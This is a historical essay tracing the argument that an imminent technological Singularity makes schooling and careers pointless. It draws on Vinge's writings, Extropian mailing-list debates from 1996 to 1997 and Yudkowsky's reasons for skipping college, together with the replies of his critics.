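# The argument that a near Singularity makes education and careers pointless, and its critics

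## What the Singularity was, and why it seemed to bear on school and work

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence and people can no longer predict the future. From the mid-1990s, some people who expected it within a decade or two drew conclusions for their own lives, arguing that a person could skip long schooling, pass up an ordinary career, or put off private life until afterwards. The public record of this reasoning begins on an email list in 1996, and some students and AI workers reason in much the same way in 2026. Critics have called this reasoning unsound, and sometimes self-serving, for almost as long.

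### Vinge's idea and his dates

These arguments rely largely on the version of the idea put forward by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, starts from computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Once hardware matches the human brain, programmers may be able to build a machine that thinks as well as a person. If they can, a machine that thinks better should follow soon. Because designing machines requires thinking, the better machine can design an even better one, and each round should take less time than the one before.

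The idea of a runaway was earlier than Vinge. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits its first clear statement to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called it an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build a machine capable of starting one within the twentieth century. Vinge focused on what the runaway would do to forecasting. He wrote that animals adapt at about the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. No animal could have foreseen what people would do with that ability, and people would be just as unable to foresee what minds that surpassed their own would do. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their job was to extrapolate in detail and they kept running into an "opaque wall across the future".

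A friend pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been saying for about three decades that human-level machines were thirty years away. So Vinge gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

The basis for such a range was loose. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in 10 to 40 years. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own window. But one minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. Bostrom gives the doubling time of computing power under Moore's law as 18 months to two years.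 At that rate, the smaller gap would close in 15 to 20 years and the larger one in 50 to 66, or between 2042 and 2058. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, hardware progress might stall before closing it, and there might never be a Singularity.

Vinge nevertheless kept to his dates. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, included in the 2013 reprint, *Technological Singularity*, he called the range still "reasonable". In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he described the Singularity as "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic future. By 2010 friends were asking whether things were on schedule, and he repeated the same range in *The Technological Singularity* (2010). In December 2026, four years of that range remained.

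For anyone choosing a course of study, though, the window was very wide. A person who turned 18 in 1996 would be 27 when it opened and 52 when it closed. A newly trained doctor or academic has barely begun to earn at 27, but by 52 most of a career is over and the training has long since paid for itself. Vinge gave no probabilities for the years in between, so a student could accept everything he wrote and still not know whether college was a waste of time.

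The 2003 notes bear on the choice in two further ways. Vinge set out there what he now thought the strongest argument against a Singularity: that people would get the hardware and never learn to organise it. He offered a half-joking law under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount, however large the machines became, and programmers would spend centuries coping with old code. (Their training, at least, would hold its value.)

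He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts decades or even more than a century. In a hard takeoff, a surgeon or a lawyer might work normally until the last month, so the date would matter a great deal and people would have little warning of it. A soft takeoff could reduce the value of one skill after another, giving people time to notice and retrain. Two people who both expect the Singularity in 2020 might therefore reasonably make quite different plans if they expect different kinds of takeoff.

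### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Vinge was writing about the human species and offered no view on whether a particular teenager should go to college. The Extropians were more likely to have one. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to exceed the limits of human biology, and their stated principles included "self-transformation". Bostrom recounts that Max More, a philosopher from Britain, and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) puts the first print run at 50 copies and finds that the movement's mix of technological optimism and libertarian politics set it apart. A journalist for The Observer (1995) met a "loose association" of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California.

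Their email list mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom judged it perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and recalled that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The economist Robin Hanson was a regular. The list started in 1991, but its early years have left almost no trace. In *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, More (1996) wrote that there was no archive of the first five years and that a public one had begun only a couple of weeks before. In a second message, More explained that the list had always been private until then. About 256,000 messages over 20 years survive, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, but a debate that first appears there in 1996 may well be older.

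Some subscribers, known as "Singularitarians", wanted to do more than discuss the Singularity. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* credits the term to Mark Plus. It first meant someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI who had joined the Extropians' discussions as a teenager, narrowed the meaning. He "never attended college", according to a journalist in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", and added that merely believing it possible or probable was not enough. He roughly rated helping when a chance came up as 25% commitment, looking for chances as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%.

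The change in the definition of "Singularitarian" matters because a duty to help bring about the Singularity competes for time with everything else a person might do, including attending lectures, while merely believing in it takes no time. Yudkowsky conceded that for many people the activism might so far consist of waiting for something to do. Later writers broadened the term again. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity in the 2000s, applied it to anyone who understood the idea and had reflected on what it meant for their own life.

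Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated purpose was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, meaning one that would be safe for people and good to them. The history on the institute's own website describes the original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that giving such a machine human values was a serious problem in its own right, and most of the research moved to that. In January 2013 the institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just taken over its annual conference, and the two had agreed that the institute would change its name to prevent confusion (MIRI, 2013). Today MIRI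 calls human extinction the default outcome of building superhuman AI and wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem. The reason its supporters might give for leaving school has therefore changed from hastening the Singularity to preventing it.

### Four arguments under one name

Education is a long investment. A bachelor's degree usually takes four years, and medicine is among the longest paths. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists a bachelor's degree, four years of medical school and three to nine years of residency, so an American who starts at 18 finishes at 29 or later. The return comes as higher pay over the 30 or 40 years that follow. Even people who expect no Singularity question whether it covers the cost. *Is College Still Worth It?* (2025), on the New York Federal Reserve's blog Liberty Street Economics, observes that many Americans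 have lost confidence in college because of its price and the trouble recent graduates have finding good jobs. But the usual calculation assumes decades of work, which someone who expects the world to change beyond recognition within ten years may not be able to count on.

People have given at least four reasons a near Singularity might matter for school and work, often without separating them. The obsolescence argument is that long training is pointless because machines will make the skill worthless before the student benefits from it. The urgency argument is that school takes years away from work that someone must finish before the Singularity or a catastrophe. The postponement argument is that ordinary life can wait because success will bring unlimited time to catch up. The extinction argument is that long-term plans are pointless because AI will probably kill everyone first.

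The ideas behind all four arguments are already in Vinge's 1993 essay. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until "true technological unemployment" arrived. He thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, but that people could still influence how it went by setting its "initial conditions". He thought immortality would be achievable if things went well, and that one of the possible bad outcomes was the physical extinction of the human race. He did not turn any of this into advice, and the advice differs a good deal from one argument to the next.

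| Argument | What a student who accepts it has reason to do | What would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obsolescence | Stop, or train only for what pays off quickly | The skill keeps its value long enough to repay the training |
| Urgency | Switch to work on the Singularity, or stay if that work needs the degree | The student's work would make no difference, or there is more time than the student thinks |
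| Postponement | Put off family, leisure and money, in school or out of it | Success does not come within the student's lifetime |
| Extinction | Drop plans with a distant payoff and take what is good now | People survive |

The obsolescence and urgency arguments are easy to confuse because both can lead a student to leave university. A student who leaves because they think medicine will soon be worthless has no particular reason to do anything else, while one who leaves to do urgent work has taken on something harder than the degree. Different evidence also bears on each argument. Good evidence that doctors will be earning well in 2045 would refute the obsolescence argument for a medical student but not the urgency argument, provided the urgent work really had to be done sooner. Conversely, a person convinced that machines will take every job may see no way to affect the outcome, and so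 no reason to act urgently. The urgency argument can even favour more schooling, if the urgent work is research that only a well-trained mathematician can do.

The arguments from postponement and extinction conflict more openly. Someone who expects unlimited time after the Singularity loses little by putting off friends, travel or children for a few years, while someone who expects to die in it has good reason to have those things now. Many people give some probability to each outcome, and they need actual numbers to say which argument is stronger. The nearness of the Singularity doesn't settle the question, because it strengthens both arguments.

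These arguments also fit poorly with the idea they start from. If people cannot predict anything past the Singularity, they cannot predict that a degree will be worthless or that they will have endless time for the life they put off. Yudkowsky described this strict position, that there is no point in guessing what lies beyond the Singularity, as one of several that Singularitarians held. Anyone who holds it can say only that people can no longer count on 40 years of ordinary wages, which is a reason to value a degree less but not to consider it worthless.

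Proponents of the obsolescence argument can avoid this problem by basing it on the years before the Singularity. Vinge thought in 2010 that those years should be easier to foresee than the ones after it. But in 1993 he had forecast that, in the years before, productive work would belong to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". A student who believed that and hoped to be in the fraction might reasonably have stayed in school longer.

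## 1996 and 1997: the first dispute over whether the idea makes people stop working

Vinge did not say what a near Singularity meant for his readers' jobs. By December 1996, in the first year of their mailing list's public archive, the Extropians were arguing about whether people who believed in the Singularity would keep working at all, though they were not yet discussing degrees.

### "Staring into the Singularity"

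Much of the argument was a reaction to one enthusiast, Yudkowsky. On 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* that he had put his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the web, and recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth". By his own summary, he argued in it that people cannot comprehend minds smarter than their own, so discussing life after the Singularity is futile. He also offered readers an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

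The essay derived the Singularity partly from computing speed. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the passage from a later version. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of researchers' work, and that the researchers are AIs running on those computers. Once the AIs match people, the next doubling takes two years. They then work twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4, so speed would grow without limit within four years. The later version gave 2021 as the expected date for computers to match the brain, which would put the end of the series in 2025. The argument assumes that research is limited only by the speed of thinking. If a chip factory takes two years to build however fast its designers think, the doubling times stop getting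 shorter.

The "Interim Meaning" came from a separate argument, which Yudkowsky explained on the list over the following weeks. On 3 December he wrote that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, for example, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. These chains end in goals that come from evolution or upbringing and that nobody has justified. A real meaning of life would be a goal that justified itself, and he had not found one. But if any worthwhile goal exists, then finding out what it is must also be worthwhile, as a step towards achieving it. In a message of 14 December, Yudkowsky said that his way of finding out was to create smarter minds. In February, Yudkowsky (1997), in *The Religion of Arbitrary Value*, insisted that he could argue for this goal to someone who did not already hold it, unlike people who call a thing meaningful because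 they enjoy it.

Even if every step holds, the argument supports reaching the Singularity but gives little guidance on how fast to get there. A person who does not know what matters has some reason to go carefully, in case rushing would destroy it. In 1996 Yudkowsky saw little danger of that, because he was sure that "the Powers will be ethical" ("Powers" was Vinge's word for superhuman minds). In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) admitted that he "got large chunks of it wrong". He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but no longer felt sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms.

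For a reader with a job, the "Interim Meaning" was an argument for urgency. It told people to work harder at certain things and did not tell anyone to stop working.

### The thread of December 1996

Yudkowsky was the first of the disputants to complain about idleness. On 28 November, in *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) introduced himself to someone who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine. He wrote that other subscribers had talked about getting in touch, but "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign to these people". Two days later he outlined a letter whose "sole goal" was to infect most of the human race with the idea of the Singularity. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, answered that some members found the strong version of the idea more cultish than extropianism in general, and asked how Bangladeshi and African peasants would take it.

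Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist and one of the list's most influential voices, objected that too many Extropians saw the Singularity as inevitable and easy. "I HATE THIS SILLY MEME!" he wrote, in a message that Forste (1996) quoted in *Singularity-worship* on 2 December. He thought the Singularity was a neat idea of Vinge's that fitted some trends but had no more real support than the inevitability of the dictatorship of the proletariat, and he wanted to see a well-researched paper from anyone who had better evidence. He did not mention that Marxists, too, had long had to explain why anyone should work for a revolution they considered inevitable.

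Eric Watt Forste agreed with Sandberg and changed the comparison from politics to religion, writing of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity". (In some Protestant teaching, Christ takes believers up to heaven in the Rapture.) Other critics developed that comparison for years afterward. Forste pointed out that subscribers could not agree on what the Singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good. He also asked how many of them were helping with free software such as Linux, which he thought might matter a great deal to later technology.

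James Rogers replied within two hours. He called the Singularity "an excuse not to do anything" because "the Singularity will do it", and said people should act as though it would never happen, "if only to get things done". Rogers was writing a free database for Linux. His rule is simple to follow, and he gave up nothing by following it, since he doubted the Singularity anyway. Someone who gave it an even chance of happening within ten years would give up more, because they would have to ignore that belief when choosing between a two-year project and a twenty-year one.

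Yudkowsky answered all of them that evening. He wrote that people should solve some problems before the Singularity, including the nature of consciousness, ways to raise human intelligence, nanotechnology and AI. Others, such as whether anyone could revive people frozen at death, could wait for the Powers. People needed answers to those only so far as the answers changed what they did now. He wrote that he too hated a meme, any meme that applied to events after 2010. He proposed creating smarter-than-human minds as soon as possible and letting them handle the rest, and he asked, "how do we get from there to inactivity?"

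One of the lines Yudkowsky was answering in December warned that the Singularity had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Its author is uncertain. The following August Yudkowsky credited it to Sandberg, qualifying this with "I believe". But someone replying to Sandberg probably wrote it, because Yudkowsky's December message quotes Sandberg's outburst one level deeper than the warning and addresses the retort to "Lyle and More". Sandberg made much the same charge himself three days after that message.

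Yudkowsky's division answers the charge of idleness well in his own case, because someone who has chosen to work on consciousness and AI has plenty to do, and setting aside worries about the far future frees time for that work. But the division depends on a date, the end of 2010, which was 14 years off in December 1996. If the probability is spread evenly over Vinge's window, only a fifth of it falls by then. An American who began studying for a medical career that autumn, at 18, would have qualified in 2007 at the earliest, with three years of practice before Yudkowsky's horizon and the rest of their career after it. Yudkowsky did not conclude in the thread that such training was pointless, but a reader who took the horizon as literally as he stated it could easily have done so.

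Yudkowsky's confidence also bothered Sullivan, who objected the next day that nobody can assume a curve of rising intelligence will keep going, since it might level off at some universal limit. He added that future minds might invent things far faster than people do and still produce results that people could understand. They were still arguing in January, when Yudkowsky protested that critics had left out the first stage of his timeline, the cognitive science that had to come before the Singularity. Sullivan replied that he had thought they were attacking the Singularity stage itself. Similar confusion about what was in dispute runs through the whole thread. Sandberg and Sullivan doubted that the event was coming, while Rogers thought that believing in it was bad for people whether or not it came. Yudkowsky's list of work to do addresses only Rogers's objection.

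On 5 December Peter McCluskey argued that the idea was one of the most powerful motivators possible. He reasoned that the more sudden the change to a world run by machine intelligence, the easier it is to imagine one person making the difference between hostile machines and friendly ones. Sandberg granted that McCluskey might feel that way, but wrote, "My guess is that 95% of all people would become passivated by this". He thought that people who were told individuals can change the entire future would become frightened of making a mistake, or of someone else making one, and that most would probably ask their politicians to make sure it never happened.

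Sandberg offered no data for the 95%, and he was guessing about people who shrink from responsibility for the future of the world, not people who resign from their jobs. An accountant who is terrified of superhuman AI and writes to a member of parliament about it will most likely keep working.

McCluskey, who defended the idea, provided better evidence when he admitted that it made him "more complacent" about a few things, such as research into cryonics, the freezing of the newly dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He added that these would not have been high on his list anyway. Eugene Leitl replied, "The harm's done, already." He argued that the Singularity was not certain, because growth that looks explosive can flatten out and delay it indefinitely, and a person on their deathbed would then need a good freezing method, which nobody had developed. He added that cryobiology,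 unlike computing, had so few professionals that one competent newcomer would make a large difference. Two days later Paul Wakfer, who was doing and promoting cryonics research, agreed. He had long believed that such hopes had been at best a mixed blessing for the field, and he called it "insane" for people who wanted to see the future to do virtually nothing to improve freezing methods.

Cryonics does not fit neatly into either of Yudkowsky's two kinds of problem, because reviving people can wait for the Powers but freezing them cannot. People were neglecting the freezing, though it is harder to tell how much of that neglect came from belief in the Singularity. Leitl blamed the idea, but he added in a postscript that he was not doing cryonics research either and had not signed up to be frozen.

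### The professor with the chickens

Yudkowsky (1997) reopened the question on 21 August in a message titled *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*. He recalled that the previous December he had found it unbelievable that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait for it. Since then, a professor he knew had read "Staring into the Singularity", liked it, and remarked, "Perhaps I'll retire, since everything I do is going to be obsoleted anyway."

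The professor was working on more efficient chickens. Yudkowsky asked whether the work wasn't already useful, and whether feeding more people wouldn't help them reach the Singularity. The professor saw the point and decided not to retire. Yudkowsky followed this with several lines of question marks to express his feelings, then publicly conceded that "it looks like Sandberg was right" and the idea could lead to passivity after all. He asked the list how to present the idea so that nobody would repeat the mistake.

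This is the earliest known case of someone applying the obsolescence argument to their own career, and Yudkowsky, whose essay had prompted it, rejected the argument. As far as the message shows, he agreed that machines would one day make the research obsolete, but he disagreed that this was a reason to retire. He was right. The fact that a machine will do a job better in 2015 is no reason to leave it undone in 1997 if the results are useful in the years between. The professor had also presumably finished his training decades before, so retiring would not have recovered the time he spent on it. If anything, someone whose skill will soon be worthless has a reason to use it while it is still useful.

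Unlike the professor, a student still has to spend time and money on training and has not yet gained anything from it, so the professor's mistake does not prove that a student who reasons the same way is wrong. It does show how easily people can slip from "this will be obsolete" to "this is worthless", since a working scientist did so about research whose value he was well placed to judge.

The anecdote is weak evidence about readers in general, because it is one participant's account of a single conversation. "Perhaps I'll retire" may have been partly a joke, or the thought of a man who was ready to retire and had found a flattering reason. The professor also changed his mind after a question or two, and no one knows how many people read the essay in its first nine months, so we can't calculate how often it had this effect. But even one such reader is enough to refute Yudkowsky's claim in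 December that his idea could not lead anyone to inactivity.

The professor's case supports Sandberg less than the title of the message suggests. Sandberg had predicted that people would freeze at the thought of so much responsibility, while the professor thought that his work had stopped mattering. A second reader, Rick Knight, soon reported a different reason for losing motivation. He had found "a well of apathy" building inside him as he read the essay and recent posts, because he felt forbidden to imagine the world after the Singularity. If he had to think only about how to get to "who knows where", he lost interest. Dan Clemmensen replied on 25 August and defended the ban, arguing that a superhuman mind could do anything that physics allows, which made rational discussion of its plans closer to theology than to science. He suggested discussing the years before the Singularity instead.

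These exchanges include reports of a clear effect on four people's drive to work: McCluskey and Yudkowsky felt spurred on, Knight felt discouraged, and the professor was discouraged for the length of a conversation. These cases can neither confirm nor refute Sandberg's figure of 95% reacting with passivity. If the figure were right, four people picked at random would include two or more enthusiasts only about 1.4% of the time, but these four weren't picked at random. People excited by an idea are the most likely to post about it, and a reader who had quietly given up would probably have left the list too.

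The replies to Yudkowsky's request for advice were more useful than the score. Shaun Russell wrote the next day that people have to make the Singularity happen, and that it would take "all technical people in their respective trades". If everyone stopped work to worship it, it would never come. His advice was to begin by explaining how people could bring it about. That is a good answer to anyone who expects the Singularity to arrive by itself, but it leaves a gap. If everyone stopped there would be no Singularity, yet if one chicken researcher stopped it would hardly be a day late. The professor could have accepted all of Russell's message and retired. (Russell, who signed himself a poet and musician, did not explain where the non-technical trades came in.)

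Sandberg replied a week after the concession, writing that he could not stay out of a thread with that name. He distinguished passive optimism ("Things will get better, so I can as well relax") from dynamic or active optimism ("We can make things better"). To encourage the active kind, he proposed telling people that their individual choices would make different kinds of Singularity more or less likely. A small elite might transcend and leave everyone else behind, all minds might merge into one, or many new kinds of being might appear at once. People might also ignore the Singularity and let it happen without trying to control it.

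This seems to conflict with his guess the previous December that telling people they could change the future would scare nearly all of them into doing nothing. The two views can be reconciled, because McCluskey had pictured one person deciding everything, which is frightening, while in August Sandberg pictured many people each shifting the odds a little, roughly as voters do. Even so, Sandberg's remedy suits someone waiting for paradise better than it suits the professor, who had said only that his research would stop being needed, not that things would get better.

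The concession had not convinced Sandberg of the Singularity either. Two days before that reply, he mentioned that only one of the four future scenarios his group had drawn up made a Singularity a noticeable possibility. In another it might occur, but humanity was more likely to branch off in very different directions, and in a third it was further off. By 1999 Sandberg was calling the capital-S version "a meme gone bad". In his view, the professor had even less reason to retire than Yudkowsky allowed, because the machines might not arrive in time to make the research obsolete.

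Yudkowsky could not use that answer, because he believed they would. He had instead given the professor two reasons to carry on: the work was useful now, and it helped bring the Singularity closer. The first reason applies to anyone whose job is worth something today. The second is much harder to satisfy, and a teenager facing several more years of classes might well conclude that neither applied to school.

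## 1998 to 2001: Yudkowsky's reasons for skipping school and ordinary life

Yudkowsky was 17 and already out of school when he conceded the point about the professor in August 1997. Over the next five years, other subscribers kept telling him to get a degree or live a more ordinary life, and his public replies are the fullest early statement of the reasons for doing neither.

### "Forever" to catch up

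In June 1999 a subscriber named Doug Jones wrote that he felt sorry for Yudkowsky, because advancing the Singularity was not a good enough reason to postpone having a life. In *Having a life*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked what reason would be good enough if that one was not. "If things work out, I'll have *forever* to catch up on my life," he wrote, adding that he planned to live forever and could "spare a few decades".

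Yudkowsky's postponement argument is that thirty years is a large part of an 80-year life but a negligible part of an endless one. This holds only if the Singularity comes while the person is alive and goes well for people.

Yudkowsky did not take that for granted. Nine months earlier, in "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", he had written that he was willing to accept a painful death, for himself and for the whole human race, as the only reward for his service. He added that his dedication would hardly change whether the probability of such outcomes was 0%, 90% or anything in between, so he was not doing the work for the time off afterwards. "Forever" was an answer that Jones might accept, but Yudkowsky said in the same message that he wasn't sure he would want what Jones called a life even then.

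He gave another reason by comparing himself to the heroine of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, a television series about a girl who has to fight vampires while finishing high school. He wrote that, like Buffy, he could do something better than anyone else in the world and so could not have a life, but that he knew better than to try. "I don't have a life," he wrote. "I have a job." This reason does not depend on immortality, since the only surgeon who can treat an epidemic ought to miss her holiday whether or not she will ever get another. But it does depend on his being better at the job than anyone else, and at 19 Yudkowsky had no finished work by which anyone could judge whether he was.

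He seems to have understood that this made the reasoning hard to pass on. He did not demand that others live as he did, and wrote that what was wise for a "Specialist" might be unwise for anybody else, even a different kind of Specialist. (Jones had signed off with "Specialization is for insects!", a line from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein.) Yudkowsky was annoyed by the rule that everyone needs a life, which he compared to being told to live for somebody's church. He also admitted that he was "neither strong enough, nor stupid enough" to live without fun, so he lived less strictly than his slogan implied.

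In August John Grigg, another subscriber, asked Yudkowsky what college he attended, what his major was and what career he wanted. Grigg had imagined a balding professor in his late fifties until he learned Yudkowsky's real age. Yudkowsky replied that the question about college "incorporates a false assumption" and that his career goal was "The Singularity, of course." He said he would probably find programming work through a temp agency, or something like it, and do "The Job," which nobody was paying him for, in his spare time. "Not having a life should cut down on expenses a bit," he added.

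The joke connects Yudkowsky's decision to postpone private life with his decision to skip college. Someone who puts off family and comfort can live on less, and so has less use for the higher wages that a degree usually brings.

### A deadline of 2010

In January 1997, Yudkowsky blamed his habit of overgeneralising on "being in a major hurry" and said his goal was to solve all the secrets of the universe within five years. On 1 January 2000, he published a document that gave a date and a reason for his hurry.

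In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and set off Vinge's runaway by redesigning itself. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and a whole industry would then improve it. Yudkowsky aimed to finish the project by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

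He explicitly presented these dates as goals, not forecasts. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future, and wrote that the target was "not the most likely date". He based the target on a race between superhuman AI and nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He believed that nanotechnology would lead to a war capable of destroying all life on Earth, and that a superhuman AI could prevent this if it arrived first. His "probable deadline" for that was 2010. The longest section of the plan covered what to do if nanotechnology arrived first.

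The claim that school is useless can be answered by pointing to something useful that people learn there. The deadline gave students a reason to leave even if the teaching was excellent, because school would take up most of the remaining time. Someone who read the plan on the day it appeared and started college that autumn would have graduated in mid-2004, at most about a year before the preferred date. If they also earned a doctorate, and the two degrees took eight years, they would have finished in 2008, well after the preferred date and two years before the later one.

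The rest of the plan also depended on the date. Yudkowsky expected the nonprofit he wanted to found to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. He thought that would probably be enough to reach the Singularity given unlimited time, but he wanted something bigger because time was probably limited.

A target like this can be sensible even if the danger will most likely come later, much as a traveller leaves early for the airport in case of traffic. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly. He thought it "equally possible" that AI and nanotechnology would both develop at a more relaxed pace, and he concluded that people could not count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. But a student who gives up an education as a precaution loses far more than a traveller who gives up an hour, so it matters more how likely the early date is. "Can't count on" leaves that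 open, since it could describe anything from a 5% chance of disaster to a 95% one.

### Why he would not slow the race down

Another way to meet the deadline was to delay nanotechnology. "The Singularitarian Principles", which has the same date as the plan, gives several reasons why Yudkowsky had not tried to do this. He argued that if the democracies banned nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. A law against it would also lay the groundwork for a law against AI. Some people feared AI and loved nanotechnology, and if each camp tried to suppress the other's technology, both would lose to people with less foresight. He also doubted that he knew enough to steer the future by suppressing technologies, since AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply.

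Once he had ruled out delay, speed was all that remained. The urgency that a reader of these documents might feel about the next four years therefore came partly from a forecast about weapons and partly from a political judgement that regulation backfires. A reader who shared the fear of nanotechnology but thought that governments could slow it down would have had less reason to hurry. (MIRI, the organisation that grew out of the plan, now asks governments to do to AI what Yudkowsky then refused to ask them to do to nanotechnology.)

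He also wanted the Singularity to come quickly because, he wrote, 150,000 people die every day and a good Singularity would end those deaths. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way. His figure comes to about 55 million deaths a year, or roughly 100 a minute. By that reasoning, anyone whose work really does hasten the Singularity would find it hard to justify even an afternoon off.

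The same figures can support caution. About six billion people were alive in 2000, and roughly 0.9% of the population died each year. If bringing the Singularity forward by a year raised the chance that it killed everyone by more than 0.9 percentage points, it would on average cause more deaths than it prevented. For a single day, the limit on the added risk is about one chance in 40,000. Yudkowsky acknowledged the danger, but he thought someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people could choose only which came first.

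The principles are relevant to school, though none is about it, because they require a Singularitarian to act and make the Singularity each person's own goal. Under the heading "Independence", Yudkowsky wrote that if every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on alone. A student who accepted this could not leave the work to people who already had their degrees.

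This does not contradict his assurance to Jones, six months before, that he did not ask others to live as he did, because the principles applied only to people who chose the name, and Yudkowsky claimed no authority over them. Still, he offered them something for joining. He wrote that he could look any starving beggar or cancer patient in the eye, and that he lived free of the usual background guilt of life in a rich country. "All you have to do is try to help save the world." This offer is attractive to a conscientious 18-year-old, and it does not depend on whether their help makes any difference.

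### "Can I have those six years back?"

Eugene Leitl, who had said in 1996 that belief in the Singularity was harming cryonics research, pressed Yudkowsky harder about university than any other subscriber did. In March 2001 Leitl told him to join a university and plan on producing results by the age of 25, which meant starting at 19, or 20 at the latest. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Eugene turns strange*, replied that he was 21 and had already missed that deadline, and that he was not going to university, "Period." He was by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute. He wrote that he had the perfect job and would trade salaries with Bill Gates, but not jobs, and he saw no reason to leave it and put off coding until he was 25. The two had already argued about this when he was 18, and he warned that he would treat any more such advice as an attack on his reputation.

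Leitl answered the next day that missing the deadline was exactly his point. Like Yudkowsky, he argued that time was running out, but he meant the time in a person's own life. He wrote that other people's expectations produce a sequence of windows of opportunity that close, and that as the brain ages, a person can still get results but has to work much harder for them. Someone who throws himself into a terrific project may also find out late that it is a dead end and "terribly hard to backtrack" from. Leitl said he was offering the advice because nobody had given him any at that age.

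Two weeks later Yudkowsky wrote that he would love a doctorate if he could get it in a month instead of eight years. This implies that he thought the degree was worth at least a month of his time but less than eight years, and in 2002 he lowered the upper limit by saying that it was not worth "four or eight years". His case against college rested almost entirely on how scarce he thought those years were.

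Wired interviewed him that same April. On this subject it quoted only his words about living "on a shorter time scale". The reporter paraphrased him as saying this was why he had shunned formal education, which fits what he had just told Leitl. He also said that if AI came late, there would be 50 years to plan.

The clearest version of the argument came in November 2002, when Yudkowsky was seeking money for a research fellowship at the institute. Hal Finney, a programmer and long-standing subscriber, again advised him to get a degree, which Finney thought would give him credibility and so make funding easier to get. Eric Drexler, whose writing had made nanotechnology famous, had needed to do the same. Finney realised that this might look like a detour to someone still aiming for a Singularity in 2008, but he had never found that date credible.

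In *The nature of academia*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied by imagining that in 2008 it suddenly looked as though enormous computing power would be available by 2010, and that people needed a complete theory of safe AI at once. He asked, "Can I have those six years back?" The reasoning is that a person who skips college still has decades to attend if AI comes late, but a person who attends cannot recover the time if AI comes early. A student can find this persuasive even while thinking, as Finney did, that 2008 is very unlikely.

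The asymmetry depends on the claim that a person can go to college later, which Leitl had denied. On the same day as Finney's message, another subscriber, Lee Daniel Crocker, supplied a small piece of evidence for Leitl's side. He wrote that he occasionally came to the same conclusion about himself but had never acted on it, though nothing prevented him from enrolling. With 20 years of programming experience he could stay in work without a degree, and being a 40-year-old freshman had never appealed to him. He asked whether anyone knew of a respectable shortcut.

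Yudkowsky also answered Finney's point about credibility, drawing the opposite lesson from Drexler's career. Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler had "played by all the rules" and that, as far as he could tell, this had not helped. People who had mocked nanotechnology kept mocking it, and the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley could dismiss Drexler's calculations without doing any of his own. Yudkowsky believed that scientists accept a correct theory despite all opposition once there is experimental evidence, but that until then reputation counts for more than argument, and someone always has more reputation. He expected sceptics who now asked to see a doctorate to ask for the experiment later, and thought the institute could hire someone with a doctorate if it ever needed one.

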